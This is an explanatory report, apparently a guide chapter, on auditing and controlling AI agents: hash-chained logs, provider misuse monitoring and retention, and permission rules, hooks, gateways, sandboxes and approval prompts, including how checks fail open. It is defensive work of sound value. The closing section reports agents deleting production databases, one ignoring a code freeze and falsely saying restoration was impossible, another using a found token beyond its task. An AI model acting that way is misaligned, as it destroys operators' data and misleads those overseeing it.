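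The Compliance API beta leaves out Claude Code on the web and any session that runs through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. If the retailer's developers use Claude Code through Bedrock, the retailer has to collect the records of those sessions itself. For tool calls, the announcement mentions only web tools and MCP servers, so a customer should check whether the transcripts also include commands that Claude Code runs on a developer's machine.

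## Keeping logs intact, and who holds them for how long

An auditor can rely on the log of the jacket refund only if nobody has changed it. A supervisor hiding a bad approval, or an intruder who has taken over the agent's computer, may have both a reason to change it and the means. For this reason, AWS considers it a common mistake to keep audit logs in ordinary editable storage.

### A chain of three records

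A hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's log format, produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same code, even a tiny change to the input gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. An auditor who noted a record's hash last month can recompute it today to check whether the record has changed.

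The logging software must format each record the same way every time, because an extra space would change the hash. Sharif therefore requires a standard order and spacing for the fields.

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the previous record. Storing each hash beside its own record would not help much, since anyone who edits the record could replace the hash too. The table shows a chain of three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The log contains the first three columns, and the checking software computes the last.

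| Record | Content | Stored hash of the previous record | Computed hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00, refund agent starts | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:12, agent refunds $240 for a jacket | 7c1e | b042 |
| 3 | 10:00:40, run ends | b042 | e95d |

Suppose somebody changes $240 to $80 in record 2. The checking software then does the following:

1. It confirms that record 1 has no stored hash, as the first record should not.
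2. It computes the hash of record 1, gets 7c1e, and finds the same code in record 2.
3. It computes the hash of record 2 and gets 51fa, but record 3 contains b042, so the check fails.

Under Sharif's rules, the software reports the break at record 3, even though somebody altered record 2. An investigator should check both records, because changing the hash stored in record 3 would cause the same failure. Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because record 3 would then follow record 1, whose hash (7c1e) doesn't match the one stored in record 3.

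The chain alone has two weaknesses. No later record contains the hash of record 3, so a change to record 3 goes unnoticed. Somebody who controls the whole file can also change record 2 and put 51fa into record 3, and the chain will still pass every check.

### Checkpoints and write-once storage

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, kept where the people who run the log can't change it. The retailer might send one to its outside auditor every hour. If the auditor has e95d and somebody then rewrites records 2 and 3, the new record 3 has a different hash, which won't match the auditor's copy. Each hash depends on the one before, so one short code protects all the earlier records. Records written since the last checkpoint aren't yet protected this way.

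Checkpoints can also reveal missing runs. In Sharif's format, each run has its own chain, so deleting an entire run leaves no broken link. The auditor would notice the deletion if it held a checkpoint for a run that the retailer could no longer produce.

The logging software can also sign a record or checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Sharif makes signatures optional and uses the agent's own key to produce them. An intruder who controls the agent's computer may be able to sign false records with that key, so it is safer for a separate system to hold the signing key.

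Customers of large cloud companies may already have checkpoints. AWS CloudTrail, for example, produces a chain of digest files that customers can use to check their logs. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that this relies on trusting AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to a dispute.

Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them until a set date. For logs that an organisation needs for compliance, AWS recommends its S3 storage service with Object Lock in compliance mode. A hash chain can reveal that somebody changed the $240, but the write-once copy still has the original figure. Write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives, so the harness should send records as it produces them, not in a nightly batch.

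The lock can also cause trouble. If the refund agent copies a customer's card number into a record that the retailer has locked for seven years, the retailer can't remove the number during that time.

### What an intact log can't prove

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete. If somebody uses a stolen credential to make a refund outside the harness, the chain will have no gap, so the retailer still has to compare the log with the payment ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

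A record may also have been false from the start. If the agent refunds $240 but faulty software records $80, the hash protects the wrong figure. An intruder who takes over the logging computer at noon can write whatever they like from then on, but the auditor can still verify the morning's records against an earlier checkpoint. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this limit in a 1999 paper on secure audit logs.

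Some processors have an isolated area that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside it. If the gateway for tool calls ran there, an auditor could check that nobody had replaced it with a version that skips some records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that somebody could still steal the key used to produce the proof.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder combines these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call and records what the agent proposed, which checks and approvals followed, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

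The recorder puts a small record with a hash of each event's content into the chain and stores the full content separately in encrypted form. Each event has its own encryption key, so the retailer can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works when the retailer cooperates, but if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can work out the key to every event in that batch.

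After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree. It hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a refund was in the batch, the retailer needs to supply only seven other hashes instead of the other 99 records. The recorder combines the root with the code for the previous batch, which makes a missing batch detectable. It publishes the resulting 32 bytes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

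The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events in ten places. The table shows how many of these changes each version of the system detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete a record | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder records | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show different people different histories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

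The hash chain missed changes to the last record, as in the three-record example. The tampering in the bottom row resembles somebody rewriting the whole chain, and only an outside checkpoint detected it. There were no false alarms. These results confirm that the software works as designed, but they are little evidence of how it would fare against a skilled intruder.

The recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event. The paper presents this as added time, but its plain log took 20 microseconds, so the recorder added closer to 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event, or about half a gigabyte per million events. Roughly one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. A live system could send the transaction in the background. These delays are negligible next to a payment that takes most of a second.

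The price of the checkpoints depends on the blockchain and the batch size. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of 10 would cost $22.95 on the cheaper network, and at one event a second no record would wait more than about ten seconds for a checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the cost falls to 23 cents and the longest wait rises to about 17 minutes. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

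The researchers also compared ways of searching the records for a particular safety check. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's named fields returned just that one. The plain log was a weak baseline, and any log with well-named fields would probably do about as well as the recorder. The evaluation used artificial data, except for 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent, which the researchers used to check the timings.

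Most organisations don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a shared public log. A blockchain is most useful when the parties never agreed on whom to trust. It might help if the retailer and its helpdesk company disputed who authorised the $240 refund, but they could also have named an auditor in their contract. Somebody still has to preserve the records themselves, because the blockchain holds only codes. If the retailer loses a record, its code proves only that the record once existed.

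### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles divide the work.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control |
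| 26 | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs that are under their control |

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. The Act doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, a point Bindschaedler and colleagues make about Article 12.

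The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants probably would, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment. If the retailer bought that agent from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the retailer the deployer. The vendor would be responsible for logs that only it can reach, and the retailer for logs on its own systems.

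These duties are not yet in force. Under the original Act they would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports
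- 2 August 2028, a year later than before, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three logging articles. The European Union attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

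Many pages still give the old date. In the March version of Sharif's draft, for example, the logging duty takes effect in August 2026. Article 111 also contains transitional rules for systems already on the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes them from the amended text.

### Why Anthropic started keeping prompts for 30 days

A model provider may keep its own record of what the retailer's agents do. Each time an agent calls a hosted model, it sends the provider a prompt, which may contain a customer's complaint, a contract or source code. Some organisations have therefore negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs.

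On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) by default for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as espionage or data extortion, becomes visible only when software can compare many requests. For example, each request a thief makes with a stolen credential may look ordinary. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

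By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Many customers in regulated industries accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they would have had to add Anthropic to their list of trusted data vendors, notify their own customers and change contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged papers, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers would not have been cleared to see that material, however careful the process.

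The case for keeping data for 30 days in particular is weak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but never showed that detection needs exactly 30 days.

### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026. Under EFS, stored prompts and outputs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys and subject to its access rules. In that account, Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database. The systems alert the customer to anything they find, and the customer's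 own staff investigate.

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one version in which customers store the content and another in which OpenAI does. The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's default.

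| | Anthropic's 30-day default | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI, customer storage | OpenAI, own storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and outputs | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer | Customer | OpenAI |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, though eligible customers can use their own | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview |
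| Who receives alerts | The provider's safety systems | Customer | Customer; OpenAI gets the type and severity | Customer; OpenAI gets the type and severity |
| Who may read flagged content | A few approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI only if the law requires it |

In all four arrangements somebody stores the prompts, because software can't find a pattern across sessions without a record of those sessions. "Zero data retention" therefore means the provider keeps nothing, but the customer may have to keep more than before. The monitoring software also has to read the text unencrypted, so the customer still has to trust what the provider says the software does with it.

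The two companies' systems differ mainly in what the provider learns. OpenAI receives a short signal about each problem and can use it to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees can share the content and appeal. Anthropic's announcement emphasises that alerts go directly to the customer. This suits a bank whose employee is misusing Claude, but it would be less reassuring if the customer's management were behind the misuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* does say that EFS lets the company detect and respond to misuse.

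With EFS, a regulated company also has to staff its own alert queue, as Help Net Security points out. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and transfer the data. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the monitoring window is, so customers can't tell whether the monitoring would catch an attacker who works slowly.

### What has shipped

EFS is now available, though not everywhere. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the release as a public beta for eligible organisations. The beta covers Anthropic's developer platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud,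 with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

When the monitoring finds a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer can import into its security software. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to look those up in the customer's storage. The monitoring can't replace the retailer's checks, because nothing in its published description suggests that it would take the $100 refund limit into account.

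Until EFS is available to them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for internal business. On AWS, they can do so until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's announcement. Unless AWS extends the deadline, those customers have less than a month to set up EFS, accept 30-day retention or switch models.

OpenAI had planned to start its rollout in September. Its developer documentation now includes both versions, and approved customers can set up the version that uses their own storage. The other is less voluntary, because OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and to keep that customer's content in encrypted logs. It can also retain flagged content and have people review it to investigate or prevent severe risks.

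### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR has exceptions that particularly affect agents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the features that ZDR and EFS don't cover, including its connector for MCP tool servers, Agent Skills, code execution and file storage. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its systems to block these features. If a developer adds the MCP connector to the refund agent, the calls still go through, but Anthropic keeps the data under its standard policy. The retailer would need to check its agents' settings, and the register is a sensible place to record the result.

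Outside tool servers are another gap. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a courier's tool server, the courier's retention policy applies, whatever the retailer has agreed with its model provider.

Anthropic says an employer's ZDR arrangement does not cover a developer who uses Claude Code with a personal account or another organisation's key. An administrator can require staff to log in through the employer's organisation. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

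ZDR can also weaken an organisation's own audit trail. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies transcripts of their staff's Claude sessions, doesn't capture sessions on users' machines when ZDR is in effect. A company that uses ZDR for confidentiality therefore has to collect its own record of those sessions, which it might need after an incident. Even without ZDR, a provider's 30-day store wouldn't be enough for some deployers, because the EU AI Act will require them to keep logs for at least six months.

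### What logs expose

A log of everything an agent reads can become one of the most sensitive databases in the organisation. The refund agent's transcripts contain names, addresses and complaints, and some may mention an illness that a customer gave as the reason for a late return. Agents also come across passwords and access keys, which AWS warns against logging in reasoning traces. An intruder who reached the log could use any passwords or keys recorded there to get into other systems.

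According to AWS, once personal data is in the log, every later use of the log raises data-protection questions. Hashing the data protects it only partially, because someone with a list of the retailer's customers could hash every email address and look for matches in the log.

Removing a customer's record from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted content with a tombstone, a record that preserves the chain. An auditor can then see that something is missing but can no longer check what it was, so the retailer should record who deleted it and why.

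Agent Flight Recorder can instead make encrypted content unreadable by destroying its key. To make a single event unreadable, the retailer would have to destroy the key for the whole batch, because the software can use it to derive the event's own key again. If the retailer wanted to keep the other 99 events, it would have to re-encrypt them first. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy the EU's data-protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased.

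When staff use agents for office work, logged transcripts can also show what each person asked, when they worked and how often they needed help. A manager could use records collected for security to judge somebody's performance, or find a question about sick leave that an employee thought was private. Sharif suggests using a role or pseudonym to identify anyone who overrides an agent. An auditor of the jacket refund would still need to know which supervisor approved it, so the retailer could keep a separate list of names that only a few people can consult.

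### How long to keep each kind of log

AWS suggests different periods for different kinds of log, partly to save money. The examples in the table's last column are for the retailer.

| Kind of log | AWS's suggested period | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 7 to 14 days | Detailed output from a test of a new version of the refund agent |
| Operational | 30 to 90 days | Transcripts of ordinary support tickets |
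| Compliance | 1 to 7 years, depending on the law | Refunds, approvals and refused calls |

The six-month minimum in the EU AI Act falls between AWS's operational and compliance periods. If the retailer treated a high-risk agent's logs as operational, it would delete them at least three months too early. It could instead keep them for a year with the compliance logs, or set a separate six-month period if they contain a lot of personal data.

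Investigators often need the transcript as well as the refund record. If a retailer deletes transcripts after 90 days and a customer disputes an October refund in February, the retailer still has the amount and the approval but not the message that might have contained planted instructions. One solution is to keep transcripts longer for refunds above the limit and for runs with a refused call, and delete the rest after 90 days.

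The retailer should also check its vendors' defaults. Anthropic stores transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions from users' machines for six years in its Compliance API, unless the customer has set a shorter period. Transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default limit. A company that keeps these defaults could end up with years of its employees' conversations, which an intruder could steal or a court could order it to produce.

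## Blocking dangerous actions with permissions, rules and human approval

A log can show that an agent refunded $240 for a jacket, but by then the money has gone. Preventing the refund requires interception, which means checking the tool call before it takes effect and then allowing it, refusing it or passing it to a person. Software can check every call in well under a second, but a person can't, so an organisation first has to decide which actions are dangerous enough to forbid or send to somebody for approval.

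### Which actions are high-risk

An action is riskier if nobody can undo it, or if it affects many records or people, sends something outside the organisation, moves money or changes who has access. The table applies these tests to five actions the retailer's agents might take.

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | How much does it affect? | Does anything leave the retailer? | Money or access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
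| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One order | No | No |
| Refund $80 | Only if the buyer pays it back | One order | Yes | Money |
| Email every customer | No | 40,000 people | Yes | No |
| Give an agent administrator rights | Yes, but the agent may use them first | Possibly every system | No | Access |
| Delete the production database | Only from a backup | Every order | No | No |

Deleting the production database, which holds the live orders, is probably the worst of the five actions, but a rule that covers only payments and outgoing messages would not block it. The target matters as much as the command, because deleting a copy that developers use for testing does little harm.

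OpenAI publishes a classification with four levels for its coding agent, Codex. It applies when a company has a second AI model, instead of a person, answer Codex's requests for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewing model looks for attempts to send data out, hunt for credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy something. The risk level then determines what happens:

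- low or medium: the action can go ahead if the company's policy allows it
- high: the action can go ahead only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it
- critical: Codex doesn't carry out the action

Under this scheme, a high-risk deletion might go ahead if a developer had asked for that specific deletion, but not if she had only asked the agent to tidy up. OpenAI publishes the default policy with Codex's source code, and companies can replace part of it with their own. Codex doesn't rate actions that stay inside its sandbox, because those don't need approval.

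### Credentials and the sandbox

Suppose a developer at the retailer asks a coding agent to delete an old test database. The agent picks the production database by mistake and requests its deletion.

The agent's credential is the first thing that could stop it from deleting a production database. The team that runs the retailer's cloud account usually controls what each credential can do. If that team didn't give the agent permission to do that, the cloud provider rejects the request, whatever the agent's reason for making it. The deletion also fails if the login service is down and the agent needs a fresh token, but a long-lived key would keep working.

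A narrow credential offers less protection if the agent can also find a broader one. In the cloud version of Codex, passwords and keys are available only during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

A sandbox restricts which files an agent's commands can open and which network addresses they can reach. The developer or the company's administrators choose the restrictions, and the operating system enforces them. On a developer's computer, Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and allows changes only in the project folder and temporary folders, so a command to delete a cloud database couldn't reach the database. The developer can approve an exception or turn the sandbox off. OpenAI makes the sandbox compulsory for its own staff, letting Codex connect to expected addresses and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

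Codex's optional network filter blocks a connection if it can't look up the address in time. Codex's sandbox may not work inside some containers (isolated environments for running software), in which case OpenAI advises customers to rely on the container for isolation. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, so the retailer needs another check if the agent deletes databases through a tool server.

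### Rules in the harness

The harness can compare each tool call with a list of rules. In Claude Code, allow rules let a call through, ask rules make the harness ask the user, and deny rules block the call. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

For example, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` blocks every shell command that starts with `aws`, the name of Amazon's command-line tool. The rule would stop an `aws` command that deletes the production database, but it would also stop the harmless `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, even if a narrower rule allowed it. Somebody who wants to permit a few safe `aws` commands therefore can't start by denying every `aws` command.

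The harness enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction such as "never touch production" may influence what the agent tries to do, but it doesn't change what Claude Code lets it do. Developers can write rules for their own projects, and administrators can set company-wide rules that nobody else can override. Administrators can also disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command isn't a security boundary, because it matches the command's text and may miss the same program started in another way. The rules can match a parameter's exact value or a text pattern, but they can't compare numbers, so the retailer couldn't use one to block every refund above $100.

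A hook is a program that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. The hook receives the details of the call and can refuse it, make the harness ask the user, or let the call proceed without asking. For example, a refund hook could read the amount and refuse anything above a limit. A hook can't overrule a deny rule, so a faulty hook can't allow an action that the administrators have forbidden.

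Codex has similar rules for commands that run outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule can be set to allow, prompt or forbidden, and Codex applies the strictest one that matches. A rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule. The feature is still experimental.

Codex also asks for approval whenever a tool server labels a tool as destructive. This would catch the database deletion without anyone at the retailer writing a rule, but only if the tool's author had applied the label.

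### Gateways in front of the tools

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and usually belongs to a security or platform team rather than the developers. AWS made one such layer, Policy in AgentCore, generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its rules apply to every agent that uses the gateway, and the security team can change them without changing the agents' code.

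The rules are in Cedar, a language for access policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that permits a call to a refund tool when this condition is true:

`principal.getTag("username") == "John" && context.input.amount < 500`

The principal is whoever makes the request. The first half of the condition checks that the username in their login token is "John", and the second half checks that the refund amount in the tool call is under $500. The symbol `&&` means that both must be true, so John can refund $499 but not $500. If this is the only rule, nobody else can refund anything through the gateway. The code is slightly stricter than the written requirement above it, which allows John to refund "$500 or less". The retailer would want to test its own rules at exactly $100 for the same reason.

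The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, so an agent can't delete a database unless someone has written a rule allowing it. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The retailer can also describe a rule in plain English, and AWS's software translates it into Cedar and checks it for mistakes, such as a rule that is too broad or a condition that can never be true.

A gateway checks only the calls that go through it, so an agent with a database password and an open network connection could contact the database directly. The gateway also has a log-only mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test in this mode in which a $2,000 refund that the policy should have denied went through. Log-only mode is useful for trying out new rules,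 but somebody has to remember to turn enforcement on. Cisco's DefenseClaw similarly inspects every tool call but blocks dangerous ones only in its "action" mode.

Microsoft lets customers use a separate service to decide whether agents built in Copilot Studio can make each tool call. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or a program the customer has written. Before each call, Copilot Studio sends the service the user's message, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's reason for choosing the tool and the proposed inputs.

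In an example from Microsoft's developer manual, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent prepares a message that would also send a hidden copy to a suspicious address. The service blocks the email and cites the hidden copy as the reason. It can't remove the suspicious address and let the rest through because, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, Copilot Studio accepts only a decision on the whole call. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* says that when Defender blocks a call, it notifies the user and alerts the security team.

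The check has a privacy drawback because Copilot Studio's customers can't choose which data it shares with the service. If the retailer used another company's product for the check, that company would receive messages from the retailer's customers. Copilot Studio also skips the check for "classic" agents, an older type, so the retailer would need to find out which of its agents are classic.

### The system that holds the data

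The database or cloud service is the last place to stop the deletion. Its administrators or provider decide whether a deletion needs a second confirmation and whether it takes effect at once. Many services use soft deletion, which hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. The agent's request still succeeds, but the retailer can restore the data during that period.

Protection here works even when the other checks fail or the agent bypasses them. It also guards against people and ordinary scripts that make the same mistake. If it fails too, the retailer must rely on its backups.

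### When the check itself fails

When a check breaks, it fails open if it lets the action go ahead and fails closed if it blocks the action. The manuals for the four products describe different defaults.

| Check | Who configures it | If it fails or times out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook | Developers or administrators | The call usually continues to the ordinary permission rules |
| Codex automatic review | Developers or administrators | The action doesn't run |
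| AWS gateway policy | Security or platform team | AWS's overview doesn't specify |
| Copilot Studio external check | Power Platform administrator | The call goes ahead by default |

A small mistake can disable a Claude Code hook. If somebody mistypes the location of the hook's program, the user sees an error notice, but the tool call usually continues. The same happens if the program crashes, takes too long or ends with exit code 1. Code 1 is the usual signal for an error, but Anthropic reserves code 2 for blocking. Recent versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that makes a broken hook block the call instead. The retailer would want that setting for its refund hook. The permission rules are more cautious by design. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the user when it can't fully analyse a command.

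Copilot Studio gives the outside service one second to answer. According to Microsoft's announcement of the feature, the agent goes ahead if no answer arrives in that time. Microsoft's setup guide is less clear. It describes a setting that lets administrators block the request if the service is late or returns an error, but a note on the same page states that the call goes ahead if no decision arrives within a second. CrowdStrike, which sells a service that plugs into this check, reports that Copilot Studio follows the administrator's setting. CrowdStrike is probably right, but a customer can test this by connecting a service that never answers.

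AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent enforcement at the gateway but doesn't describe what happens if the policy engine is unavailable. The retailer should ask AWS about this case or test it before relying on the gateway to prevent deletions.

If the check fails closed, an outage in the checking service would stop every agent that depends on it. For an agent that only looks up orders, the retailer might accept a few unchecked calls to keep customer service running. For one that can delete databases, a wrong deletion would do much more harm than an hour's outage. Copilot Studio's administrators can configure the check separately for different environments, so the retailer could make different choices for the two agents.

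### What a human approver sees

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, the user sees a short description and the command itself. In Anthropic's example, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`. The user can allow the command once, allow it and skip the question in future, or refuse. Some prompts also include an option to hand later decisions to a second model. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working, but without a comment it normally stops and waits.

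This information is enough to judge `npm test` but may not be enough to judge a deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread at the cloud hosting company Railway, a customer identifies a deleted storage volume by a 36-character code. An approver who saw only a delete command and a code like this couldn't tell whether the volume held test data or live orders. To judge the jacket refund, a supervisor would need at least the amount, the order, the recipient and the reason for the exception.

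The approver also needs the authority to approve. In Claude Code, the developer running the session normally answers the approval prompt. If the retailer lets only its head of engineering delete production data, a developer who answers "yes" could let the agent make an unauthorised deletion.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a figure from Anthropic's engineers cited in *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide on fast.io. The guide adds that users do so without careful review, but the percentage alone can't establish that. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. Measuring carelessness would require counting how many harmful requests users approved.

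Even so, the figure shows that most prompts interrupt the user without changing what happens. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands in a morning has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may not read it closely. This is approval fatigue, and adding more prompts makes it worse. If the user also chooses to skip future questions, one hasty answer can become a lasting permission, because Claude Code saves such approvals of shell commands as rules for later sessions in the same repository. It offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

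Codex and Claude Code both use sandboxes to reduce the number of approval prompts. Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks for approval to act outside it. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, it runs sandboxed commands without asking by default, unless a rule requires approval for that particular command. The remaining prompts concern actions that are more likely to matter. This works only if the sandbox's limits are sensible. For example, if the production database is reachable from inside the sandbox, the agent can access it without a prompt.

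Approval also takes time. The agent handled the jacket ticket in 40 seconds, but if the supervisor took 20 minutes to answer, the customer would wait about 30 times as long. Checking 60 large refunds a day at two minutes each would take the supervisors two hours. That may be reasonable for refunds above $100, but it would be unreasonable for order lookups.

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask for approval. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any call that would otherwise need an approval prompt. Codex can keep some kinds of approval prompt and automatically reject others, and for unattended work OpenAI suggests in its manual a combination of settings that only lets Codex read files. A second model can also answer the approval requests, which OpenAI presents as a way to let Codex do more without a person.

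### Deletions that nothing stopped

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was only an instruction, which the agent's permissions didn't enforce, and the agent could reach live data while it was still developing the program. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing the missing check, an automatic separation between development and production databases.

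A year later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database has been destroyed. I am to blame' is how an AI reported its mistake"). Antipov attributes the damage to the agent's unrestricted permissions. If the agent had only had a credential for the test database, its mistake would have produced an error message.

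The same problem can arise with other kinds of data. In October 2026, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a television programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* adds that the programme was Swedish and that the broadcaster postponed the premiere.

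The best-documented case involves PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, because both PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted both. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours.

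Several checks were missing. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found an access token on a developer's machine. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that somebody had created the token to manage web domains, but that it could also delete storage volumes. A token limited to domains would have stopped the deletion, and so would a sandbox that kept the agent away from the token or from Railway's servers. The agent contacted Railway directly, so a gateway would have helped only if the agent had been unable to bypass it.

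Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour recovery period, but deletions through its programming interface, including this one, took effect immediately, as Railway's Abdelwahab acknowledges. Crane also points out that Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one request erased both. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread that the recovery period applied only to the website.

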